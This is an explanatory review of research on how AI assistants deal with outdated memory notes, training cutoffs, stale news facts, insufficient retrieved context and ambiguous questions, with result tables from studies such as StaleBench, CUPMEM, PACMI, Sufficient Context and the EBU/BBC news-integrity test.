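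Whether that is bad judgement is debatable. If a note from Tuesday puts the meeting in Room A and a calendar entry from Monday puts it in Room B, many people would go to Room A. The answer is wrong because the researchers gave the note a false date. Newer models are misled in a similar way by old web pages that someone has republished. A real memory could acquire false dates by accident, since a program that merges or rewrites its notes might stamp a two-year-old fact with the date of the rewrite.

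Removing a label that identified the old item as a note raised reliance on it by 23 to 39 points, depending on the model. Giving it an official-sounding source added 11 to 14 points. The smallest model relied on the note more when it came first, while the two largest relied on it less. Three Llama models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest of them responded much less to these cues. The largest model in the study has only 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for commercial assistants.

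### The old version next to its replacement

A memory often contains both the outdated and current versions of a fact as notes of the same kind, with no separate record of which is current. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the outdated version. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that when two statements conflict, the one with the higher number replaces the other. Each of the 74 questions had two contexts. The first contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and in the second, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

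Both models answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. In the second, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right (44.6%) and Qwen3-14B got 65 (87.8%). In all 50 wrong answers, the model gave the obsolete value. The two contexts were almost exactly the same length, so length can't explain the errors.

However, most of the "current" facts in this test are false in the real world. The capital of France changes from Paris to Harare, and *The Marriage of Figaro* is reattributed from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Paris" may be following the older statement, its training, or both. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that age alone causes the errors. The problem matters especially for a study of memory, because a model has usually learned nothing in training about where a private user lives or works.

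*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes instead, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's move from the team Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. These are public facts from Wikidata, a free database, rather than notes about users, but the two answering models knew few of them, getting 8.8% and 24.4% right without any notes. Similarity search ranked an outdated version of a fact first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

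The next table shows what happened when the models answered from five retrieved notes. All figures are percentages.

| How the program chose the notes | First note current | Qwen2.5-14B right | GLM-4.6 right | Qwen2.5-14B right, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity | 46.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 |
| By similarity, with the newer of the top two first | 92.5 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 |
| By name, newest first, all versions kept | 98.9 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 |
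| By name, newest first, old versions overwritten | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 |

The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because both methods put the same note first for every question and differ only in the remaining notes. Even so, Qwen's accuracy differs by 65.6 points between the two methods, and GLM's by 29.5. A developer who checked only whether the first search result was current would rate the methods as equal.

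Sorting notes by date lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9%, even though it put the right note first twice as often. The order of the notes seems to explain the drop. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five notes, sorting by date went from 22.9 points worse than plain similarity search to 13.9 points better. In the earlier tests on Wikipedia passages, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B also did much better when the current passage came last.

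Showing the year of each note removed almost all these differences, with very little downside. This works only if the program supplies the dates and, as the experiments with false dates showed, the dates are correct. Murshed found that the memory program Mem0 returned its notes without dates showing when they were valid.

Hu and Ramachandran compared using dates with a more thorough fix, which is to settle the conflict before the model reads anything. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

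| Model size (parameters) | Both notes, unmarked | Both notes, with dates and sources | Old note removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49 | 79 | 95 |
| 1.7 billion | 43 | 72 | 100 |
| 4 billion | 37 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 billion | 41 | 95 | 100 |

Dates and sources were nearly enough to stop the two larger models from relying on the old note, but not the smaller ones. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and sometimes increased that reliance. Removing the old note worked for every model, but the researchers already knew which note was old, whereas a real program has to work that out.

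### Recognising two versions of one fact

A program has to recognise that a new note concerns the same fact as an old one before it can replace the old one. This is easy if both notes contain the name "Marcelo Ebrard" and harder if the second has only "Ebrard". Murshed measured the difference by shortening the names in all notes after the first. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the first note returned was current.

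| How the program matches notes | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a set level | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| Approximate spelling of the name | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Name, with a list of short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Approximate spelling, applied to the question too | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Perfect matching of notes | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Exact matching is almost perfect when names are consistent, but it fails on five questions in six when they vary. Matching by similarity, the common method in memory programs, loses about 35 points when names vary. Applying approximate matching to the question as well as the notes recovers much of the loss without extra information. This approach slightly outperforms perfect matching of notes, because the system with perfectly matched notes still searches by similarity and sometimes fetches a note about the wrong person.

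Notes about a user would be harder to match. A user may write "my flat" in one message and "home" in the next, and Murshed's test doesn't include such references. The messages about the bike and the broken leg state different facts, so even perfect matching would leave the cycling note in place.

Murshed also ran existing memory programs on 150 of the facts, with Qwen2.5-14B answering from the notes they returned. With plain similarity search, 57.3% of the answers were correct. An older release of Mem0 reached 72.0% and a newer one 62.7%. Murshed found that the newer release no longer had the step that compares incoming notes with stored ones. Another program, Graphiti, correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use those marks. Accuracy was 59.3% with the default search and 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

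The best result came from ERASE, a published method that Murshed rebuilt from its description. For each new statement, a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five closest stored facts. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98.0% of the answers were right, compared with 86.7% for Qwen2.5-14B, partly because Qwen deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13.3% of the facts, the returned notes contained no version at all. Such deletions can lose information permanently, whereas an outdated note can still be corrected later.

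### Deciding what a new fact cancels

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a four-step prototype for the harder case in which a new fact undermines a different one.

1. A model extracts facts about the user's current state from each conversation and files them under fixed headings, such as health, location and commuting.
2. The program collects old notes that might be affected. It looks under the same heading, under headings that a model considers related (an injury may affect transport), and in a limited selection of the rest.
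3. A model decides whether to keep each old note, replace it, archive it as stale or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the program checks whether it assumes an archived fact. If so, it blocks that assumption and answers from the active notes.

When the evidence is doubtful, as with the scorpion, the program can mark the user's location "unknown". It can then stop relying on the Portland note without deciding where the user lives now.

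With GPT-4o-mini as its model, CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. It rejected 78% of the false premises in same-attribute conflicts and 75% in propagated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 30% and 14%. But CUPMEM acted on the new state in only 32% and 43% of cases, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%. Gemini would lead on the noticing and acting tests alone, averaging about 72% to CUPMEM's 64%. CUPMEM's scores for noticing and rejecting may also be too high, because no scenario penalises it for archiving a note that is still valid.

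CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario to run, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Its headings also cover only the parts of a user's life that its designers thought of. Chao and colleagues describe it as a targeted prototype rather than a general-purpose memory.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) places CUPMEM's failures to act at the answering stage, where the draft plan may rest on an old assumption even when the notes are correct. It proposes listing the assumptions in the draft and labeling each one valid, stale or unknown. For the commuter with the broken leg, this check would have to catch the assumption that the user can ride a bike, which the draft may never state.

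### Tracing the notes that depend on an old one

Conclusions drawn from an outdated fact may also remain in the assistant's memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the saved restaurant suggestions for Sydney need to be rechecked, even though no new message mentions restaurants. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep links between notes so that a program can find these conclusions. When new information replaces a note, the program marks that note as superseded, any claim it supported as needing verification, and any decision based on that claim as historical. Notes that merely resemble the old one stay active.

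Before the model answers, another step checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact. If it does, the program adds both the old and the current fact to the prompt.

The researchers tested this on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the present, one with a false premise and one about the past. PACMI gave 3 wrong answers out of 300, and the best rival method gave 29. The premise check accounted for most of the gain. Removing it raised errors on the 100 false-premise questions from 3 to 50. When the researchers instead removed the tracing of dependent notes, errors across all 300 questions rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

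Tracing had little opportunity to help in this test, since each case had only six old notes and the model usually saw the new information anyway. Wang and colleagues also did the hardest part by hand, supplying the links between notes, so the results don't show whether a program could work out that a restaurant suggestion depends on a home address. The premise check classified all 300 questions correctly, but the questions followed fixed patterns that made false premises easy to tell from questions about the past.

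The check required one extra model call per question, or 300 in total, and led to 26 fewer errors than the best alternative. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only when the retrieved notes include one that is no longer active. That would save money for an assistant whose user asks many questions and rarely reports a change.

PACMI never deletes or rewrites an old note. A rival method that rewrote notes in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, mostly because the earlier values were gone. Keeping old notes would also help the cyclist once their leg heals, because the program could restore the cycling note without waiting for the user to mention the bike again. *STALE* doesn't test whether programs restore notes that become true again, because each of its scenarios contains a single change.

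## Questions about the present when the date is missing

An assistant's notes go out of date one at a time as the user's life changes, while what a model learned in training stops at one point and ages as a whole. "Who is the current health minister?" has one answer on any given day, and it seems unambiguous to the person asking because they know the date. But a model has no clock, so unless its context includes the date, the question could refer to any health minister in its training text.

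In an invented example, Adams was minister from 2019 to March 2024, Baker held the post until June 2025, and Clark has held it since. A model's training text ends in December 2024. In that text, 900 pages name Adams as the current minister and 100 name Baker, and every page was correct when it was written. If the model's probabilities match those proportions, a user who asks in October 2026 who the minister is has a 90% chance of getting "Adams", a 10% chance of getting "Baker", and no chance of getting the correct answer, "Clark".

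The probability of an answer is in effect an average over the dates the question might refer to:

P(answer) = Σ P(date) × P(answer | date)

Periods with more training text get more weight. The last months before training usually have the least text, because people keep writing about an event for years. If the prompt states the date, the sum over periods is replaced by one term, P(answer | October 2026). That term may favour Baker, the last minister in the training text, but there is no basis for it to favour Clark.

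### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date of the newest text a model was trained on. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source can be years older than the cutoff. It gives the example of someone who asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice, when the model learned the 2022 tax code best.

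They collected about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version, using

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model learned. Cheng and colleagues call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

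Three models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the month of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy from March 2023, but they best predicted versions from 2019. FalconRW was trained on web pages up to February 2023, excluding Wikipedia's own site, but its effective cutoff was around January 2020 because other sites had copied Wikipedia's articles.

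Cheng and colleagues found two causes for the mismatch between effective and stated cutoffs. New crawls of the web bring in a lot of old text, and the programs that remove duplicates miss near-copies. Several old versions of an article can therefore outweigh a single new one. New York Times articles, which don't have many versions, gave effective cutoffs that matched the stated ones.

The models are old and small by current standards, and perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, not which answer a model would give. Most sentences in an article about Liverpool stay true from 2019 to 2023. Still, the result means that a model's cutoff is a poor guide to how recent its answers will be.

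### Medical guidelines and the year in the question

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation and turned 721 changes into multiple-choice questions for 14 models. Each question names the year of the newer guideline. The options are the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither version, and "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind for four of the models, leaving out invalid replies.

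| Model | New | Old | Neither | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the old one about five times as often as the other two wrong ones combined. The small Llama model chose the old one less than twice as often. Most of the stronger models' errors here were recommendations that had once been correct.

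Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got more recent, instead of dropping at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, which fits the invented example of the ministers. But the questions for each year cover different guidelines, so some of the decline could come from harder questions.

The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old recommendation the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that models may forget old recommendations during training. The models may instead have learned both recommendations but given too little weight to the year.

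In a further test, models said whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. Agreement should switch from the old recommendation to the new one when the new guideline comes out. GPT-5 switched at the right point in two of 55 cases (3.6%) and GPT-4.1 in one (1.8%). Three smaller models never did. Most of GPT-5's patterns (78%) were irregular.

That test is very strict. Each case requires 54 answers, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect pattern in about 6% of cases. The expected pattern also requires the model to endorse the old recommendation in years before the older guideline existed. The drop in accuracy when the year changes is better evidence that a stated year has too little influence on the answers.

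### Assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a test of how chatbots answer questions about current events. Twenty-two public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, ran the test under the EBU, their international association. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers.

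They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini's overall rate of 76% was about double that of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing, but the rates of accuracy problems for all four assistants were between 18% and 22%.

Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of factual error, though the study doesn't count it separately. Asked in late May who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general. Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier, according to the German broadcaster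 DW's own account, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister, Paul Van Tigchelt, as the current one.

Answers to questions about changing facts had significant problems more often than answers about settled ones. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Even so, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes the broadcasters' own additional questions.

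The figures have some weaknesses. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing errors more likely. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in how assistants treat their journalism. Neither weakness does much to explain why an assistant would name a dead pope as the current one.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that round to 37% in 2025, although the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish readership-research organisation repeated the study and got similar results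 for 2026. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), which still relies on the October 2025 error rates, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

### Denying that something happened

An assistant may also reject a question because the event in it is too recent. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini told a user that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

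On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning the magazine Wired asked four assistants why. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, according to its account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

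Wired called the errors expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers attribute the errors to the software that decides when to search. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computation to it.

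Search was therefore available in both products, but ChatGPT apparently didn't use it on the first morning. The Tow Center's explanation is plausible, though it rests on repeating the question once, when far more coverage was available. The cutoff still matters because it determined what information ChatGPT relied on without a search.

ChatGPT denied that Maduro had been captured because it had no record of the event, which happened 16 months after its training text ended. A model also has no record of an invented blood test such as "serum neurostatin", and doubt is the right response there. But a real event can be missing because it is recent, so a sound reply to the Venezuela question would have been "I have no record of this, and it may be too recent."

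In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar argument with Google's Gemini 3 about what year it was. He had access to the model a day before its release, and it rejected his statement that the year was 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024, that it had no internet connection at first, and that it accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search. This is one user's conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

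### Stating the date

The easiest fix is for the developer to put today's date in the model's instructions. Karpathy gave Gemini the date as a user, and a model has some reason to doubt a user's claim. His experience doesn't show whether Gemini would have accepted the same date from the developer.

A date makes clear what time the user means by "current". It also lets the model work out how long ago its training ended and qualify its answer. In the ministers example, the answer could change from "Adams" to "Baker, as of late 2024, but this may have changed". That reply would be much better, although it still wouldn't name Clark.

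Even the qualified answer depends on a roughly accurate estimate of the model's knowledge cutoff. If the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, the model could write "As of December 2024, the minister is Adams", which is wrong but looks carefully dated.

Guan and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on this fix because they put the year in the question, not in the instructions. The models they tested often failed to adjust their answers to the year, much like the models in the tests on superseded documents.

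### Searching

A search can find Clark's name. Guan and colleagues gave two models access to the medical search tools ToolUniverse and Biomni and repeated the questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and tool | Newer guideline | Older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1, ToolUniverse | 76.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1, Biomni | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5, no search | 79.7 | 37.7 |
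| GPT-5, ToolUniverse | 85.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5, Biomni | 76.6 | 43.6 |

The figures without search are higher than in the earlier table, apparently because they exclude invalid replies and "I don't know" answers. GPT-5 with ToolUniverse gained most, but it still got nearly half the questions about older guidelines wrong. In two of the four combinations, search slightly lowered accuracy on questions about newer guidelines. Guan and colleagues describe a failure in which the tools found the right guideline but also returned other pages, and the model answered wrongly. Models fail in a similar way when search results mix old and current facts.

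The broadcasters' study has examples of outdated answers with both current and old sources. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

Search may also make assistants less willing to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a monitoring company cited by the EBU and BBC, found that chatbots left 31% of its questions on news topics unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live web search. NewsGuard links this change to a rise in false answers.

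Users can help by naming the period they mean. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of news articles, received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. Its team says that it answers best when a question names a topic, a place and a period, and that more general questions are more likely to retrieve articles from the wrong time, but gives no error rates. Adding a date is easy, as in "Who is the health minister in October 2026?", but users only think to do so if they already suspect that the assistant might answer for a different month.

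## Checking the input before the model answers

Some systems check the input for defects so that users don't have to. One such check determines whether the context contains enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a classifier for this at Google and used it to study when models answer wrongly.

### What counts as sufficient

For a question Q and a context C, the definition is

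C is sufficient for Q ⇔ some answer A′ is plausible for Q, given the information in C

"Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, as a place could be the answer to a question about someone's birthplace. Context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, but one about mistyped and deleted web addresses is not, even though it covers the same subject. The story about the room is a popular myth, but the CERN passage is still sufficient because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

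The definition of sufficient context handles ambiguity well. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the context is "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient, because Paris could also be the city in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

A check for sufficient context handles outdated information badly. Context that contains only a superseded policy counts as sufficient because it supplies a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately, because a program that runs before the model answers has no correct answer to compare with. If the context contained both the old policy and its replacement, it would be contradictory and therefore insufficient, unless something in it showed which policy applied.

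### How accurate the classifier is

The classifier is a language model whose prompt contains the question, the context, the date to assume for the question and one worked example. The model first lists the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any about assumptions built into the main question. It then answers them and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

To test it, people labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and context from four existing question sets.

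| Method | Accuracy | Needs the correct answer in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the worked example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller grading model | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, without the example | 87.0% | No |
| A model that tests whether the context implies the correct answer | 82.6% | Yes |
| A text search for the correct answer | 80.9% | Yes |

Gemini's accuracy of 93.0% means it made eight errors. Its precision and recall were equal, so it must have accepted four insufficient contexts and rejected four sufficient ones. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 87–96%.

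### Wrong answers with too little context

Joren and colleagues also had models answer the hand-labelled questions. The context was insufficient for 52 of them.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
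| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude was the most reliable model when the context was sufficient, but it was wrong about eleven times as often when the context was insufficient, while GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed.

It is less clear whether insufficient context is worse than none. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without and 18.6% with. Part of that drop is expected, because many of the documents contained the answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma was wrong on 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. On one question set, a small Mistral model was wrong slightly less often with documents (59.4%) than without them (63.6%), probably because it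 was already guessing at most of the questions.

*CLADE* (2026) separates the effect of the page from the difficulty of the question. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a page that didn't mention the fact in question raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page. A page that gave only the fact's general category raised it by 14.7 points. In one case, all five models in the study named a type of bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining, with confidence as high as 1.00.

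*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. Models refused to answer 95.0% of the time when given random context, but only 74–77% of the time when common search methods supplied passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. A page that almost answers the question is riskier than an irrelevant one, which seems to make models more cautious. A good search program returns these almost-right pages when the right page is missing.

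### Selective answering

The simplest way to use the classifier is to have the model decline to answer whenever the context is insufficient. This would discard many correct answers, because the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly in the larger tests. Some of these answers came from training, some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some came from choosing the right reading of an ambiguous question.

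Joren and colleagues therefore combined the classifier's label with the answering model's own confidence. For commercial models, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and had the model judge them repeatedly. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turned the two signals into a risk of error:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)))

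The numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. The system declines when the risk exceeds a chosen limit. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If the system declines the 30 riskiest, and 24 of those would have been wrong, it gives 54 right answers out of 70. Its selective accuracy is then 77%, but it has also declined six questions the model would have answered correctly.

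Adding the sufficiency label to confidence improved results by over 10% for Gemma on one question set, at the strictest settings. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same set, the gain was over 5% at about 70% coverage. On a harder set, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the label made no difference to Gemma's results, and its weight in the fitted formula was zero.

Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers took Mistral's training examples and replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient context. The trained model abstained on 2.2% of one question set, down from 11.8% before training.

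### Newer tests

*Sufficient Context* used models from 2024. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes how the same Google team built the idea into a commercial product. The product's checker reads the question, the retrieved passages and a draft answer, then lists what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the passages cover only the first two, the system searches again for words such as "rashes".

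This is better than declining if the information exists somewhere. The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly while searching four collections, only one of which was relevant. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells. They cover the whole system, including the programs that plan and reword searches, so they don't show how much the sufficiency check contributes.

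Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the weakness in the definition directly, though only on three small models. The models answered the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one set, none contained the answer. In another, one passage contained a false answer, such as the wrong singer's name, in otherwise unchanged text.

When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models almost never answered questions from the first set but answered 41.6% of those from the second. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name and 3% were correct. In a sense, the passages did contain enough information, as the prompt required. Having the models reason step by step before answering made little difference.

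Setiawan also had the models answer without any passages, and abstain if they were confident in that answer and it differed from the one they gave with the passages. This cut the share of misleading questions they answered to 13.3%, but removed many correct answers. Like the similar fix in *ClashEval*, it could also keep a model from using a current document when the model's own knowledge is out of date.

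According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), another limitation is that most tests score a single answer per question. When the context covers only part of a question, as with the patient's allergies, the model has to answer some parts and decline others.

### Confidence scores and repeated sampling

There would be less need to check the input if a model's own doubt revealed when the input was ambiguous. One way to measure doubt is to ask the same question several times, group the answers that have the same meaning, and calculate

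semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If the answers all agree, the result is zero. This method would have exposed DeepSeek's three different guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday.

It can't expose a wrong answer that the model always gives. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that five samples with the same wrong meaning have an entropy of zero, exactly like five correct ones. If a model puts 98% on the 8:15 bus from last winter's timetable, the chance that five samples all give 8:15 is

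0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 measures of doubt on five models, including GPT-4.1. They wrote 539 clear questions and made an ambiguous version of each by removing a key detail. The score below measures how well discarding the most doubtful answers removes errors. A perfect ranking of answers by doubt scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.

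| Method | Clear questions only | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.580 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.422 |
| CoCoA-MTE, which combines probabilities and sampling | 0.605 | 0.453 |

All 16 methods did worse once ambiguous questions were included, and CoCoA-MTE did best on the mixture. The models almost never asked for clarification, so nearly all their answers to ambiguous questions counted as wrong. The researchers plot scores for one model, Gemma 3 12B, and its wrong answers to ambiguous questions looked less doubtful than its wrong answers to clear ones.

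A model can settle on one reading of a question before it answers. If it always takes "Who played Annie?" to mean the 1982 film, it will name Aileen Quinn every time and assign that answer a high probability. The samples agree because the model knows the film well, even if the user meant a different version. Goloburda and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which might consider more than one reading.

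Sampling also raises false alarms. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War looks unsure if it alternates between Royalists and Parliamentarians, although both answers are right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that the spread of a model's answers can't show by itself whether the model is wrong. An even split between two answers is ideal if both are correct, but a sign of ignorance if only one is.

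A more direct method compares readings of the question instead of answers. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model list possible clarifications of a question, merge those with the same meaning and estimate how likely each was. They then calculated the entropy of these readings. "When did the series The Office end?" would give at least two readings, one for the British version and one for the American.

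The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing scores 50%. Averaged over three sets of questions, comparing readings scored 63.3%, comparing answers scored 60.9%, and simply asking the model scored about 58%. Comparing readings needed only a small fraction of the output text that comparing answers did, because the model didn't have to answer every version of the question.

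These scores are low, even though the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result on any one set was 72%. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss a reading that requires specialist knowledge. It is unlikely to list the right meaning of a company's private code, for example, so a list with only one reading doesn't show that the reading is correct.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that confidence scores predict errors better when combined with a separate signal for ambiguity. The method needs training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, which few companies have.

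### One request, step by step

An input check can look directly for outdated or ambiguous content. In an invented example, an employee of a broadband company types "Acct PND-3, per the 2024 policy, is a refund due?" in October 2026. A search program has placed the 2024 refund policy in the model's context. Under this policy, customers who close an account get a refund for any unused months they have paid for.

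"PND" looks like "pending", so a model without further help might guess that meaning and reply, with no sign that it is guessing, "No. The payment on this account is still pending, so no refund is due yet."

1. **Find undefined terms.** A program flags "PND-3" because it combines capital letters with a digit and has no definition in the context. The program also searches the company's account numbers and finds no match, so "PND-3" probably isn't an account number.
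2. **Look them up.** The company's glossary defines PND-3 as "customer has asked to close the account, equipment not yet returned". With this definition, the model's answer changes from no to yes, because the 2024 policy grants a refund on closure.
3. **Attach the source, date and validity period.** According to the company's register of documents, the 2024 policy applied from 1 January 2024 to 31 March 2026. The program also fetches its replacement, under which the company pays the refund only after the equipment comes back.
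4. **Flag expired or conflicting items.** The 2024 policy has expired, and the two policies give different answers. An expired policy can still govern an older case, however. If the company applies the policy in force on the day a customer asks to close an account, the answer depends on a date that the request doesn't contain.
5. **Choose a reply.** The assistant can now answer, answer with an assumption stated, ask or decline.

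If the employee had named the customer, the program could have looked up the date and the model could have answered. Without a name, it is best for the assistant to ask, "When did the customer ask to close the account?" In an email, where a question might delay the answer by a day, the assistant could instead write, "Assuming the customer asked after 31 March 2026, no refund is due until the equipment is back." If the glossary had no entry for PND-3 and nobody was available to ask, the assistant should decline to answer and name the code it couldn't identify.

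The glossary has to be the company's own, because a medical dictionary might expand "PND" as "postnatal depression", and a web search can return a false definition, as happened with the invented disease bixonimania. A sufficiency classifier might have stopped the request at the first step, because the code had no definition. But it would probably have judged the context sufficient after the second step, and the model could then have promised a refund under an expired policy.

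### Which steps need a model

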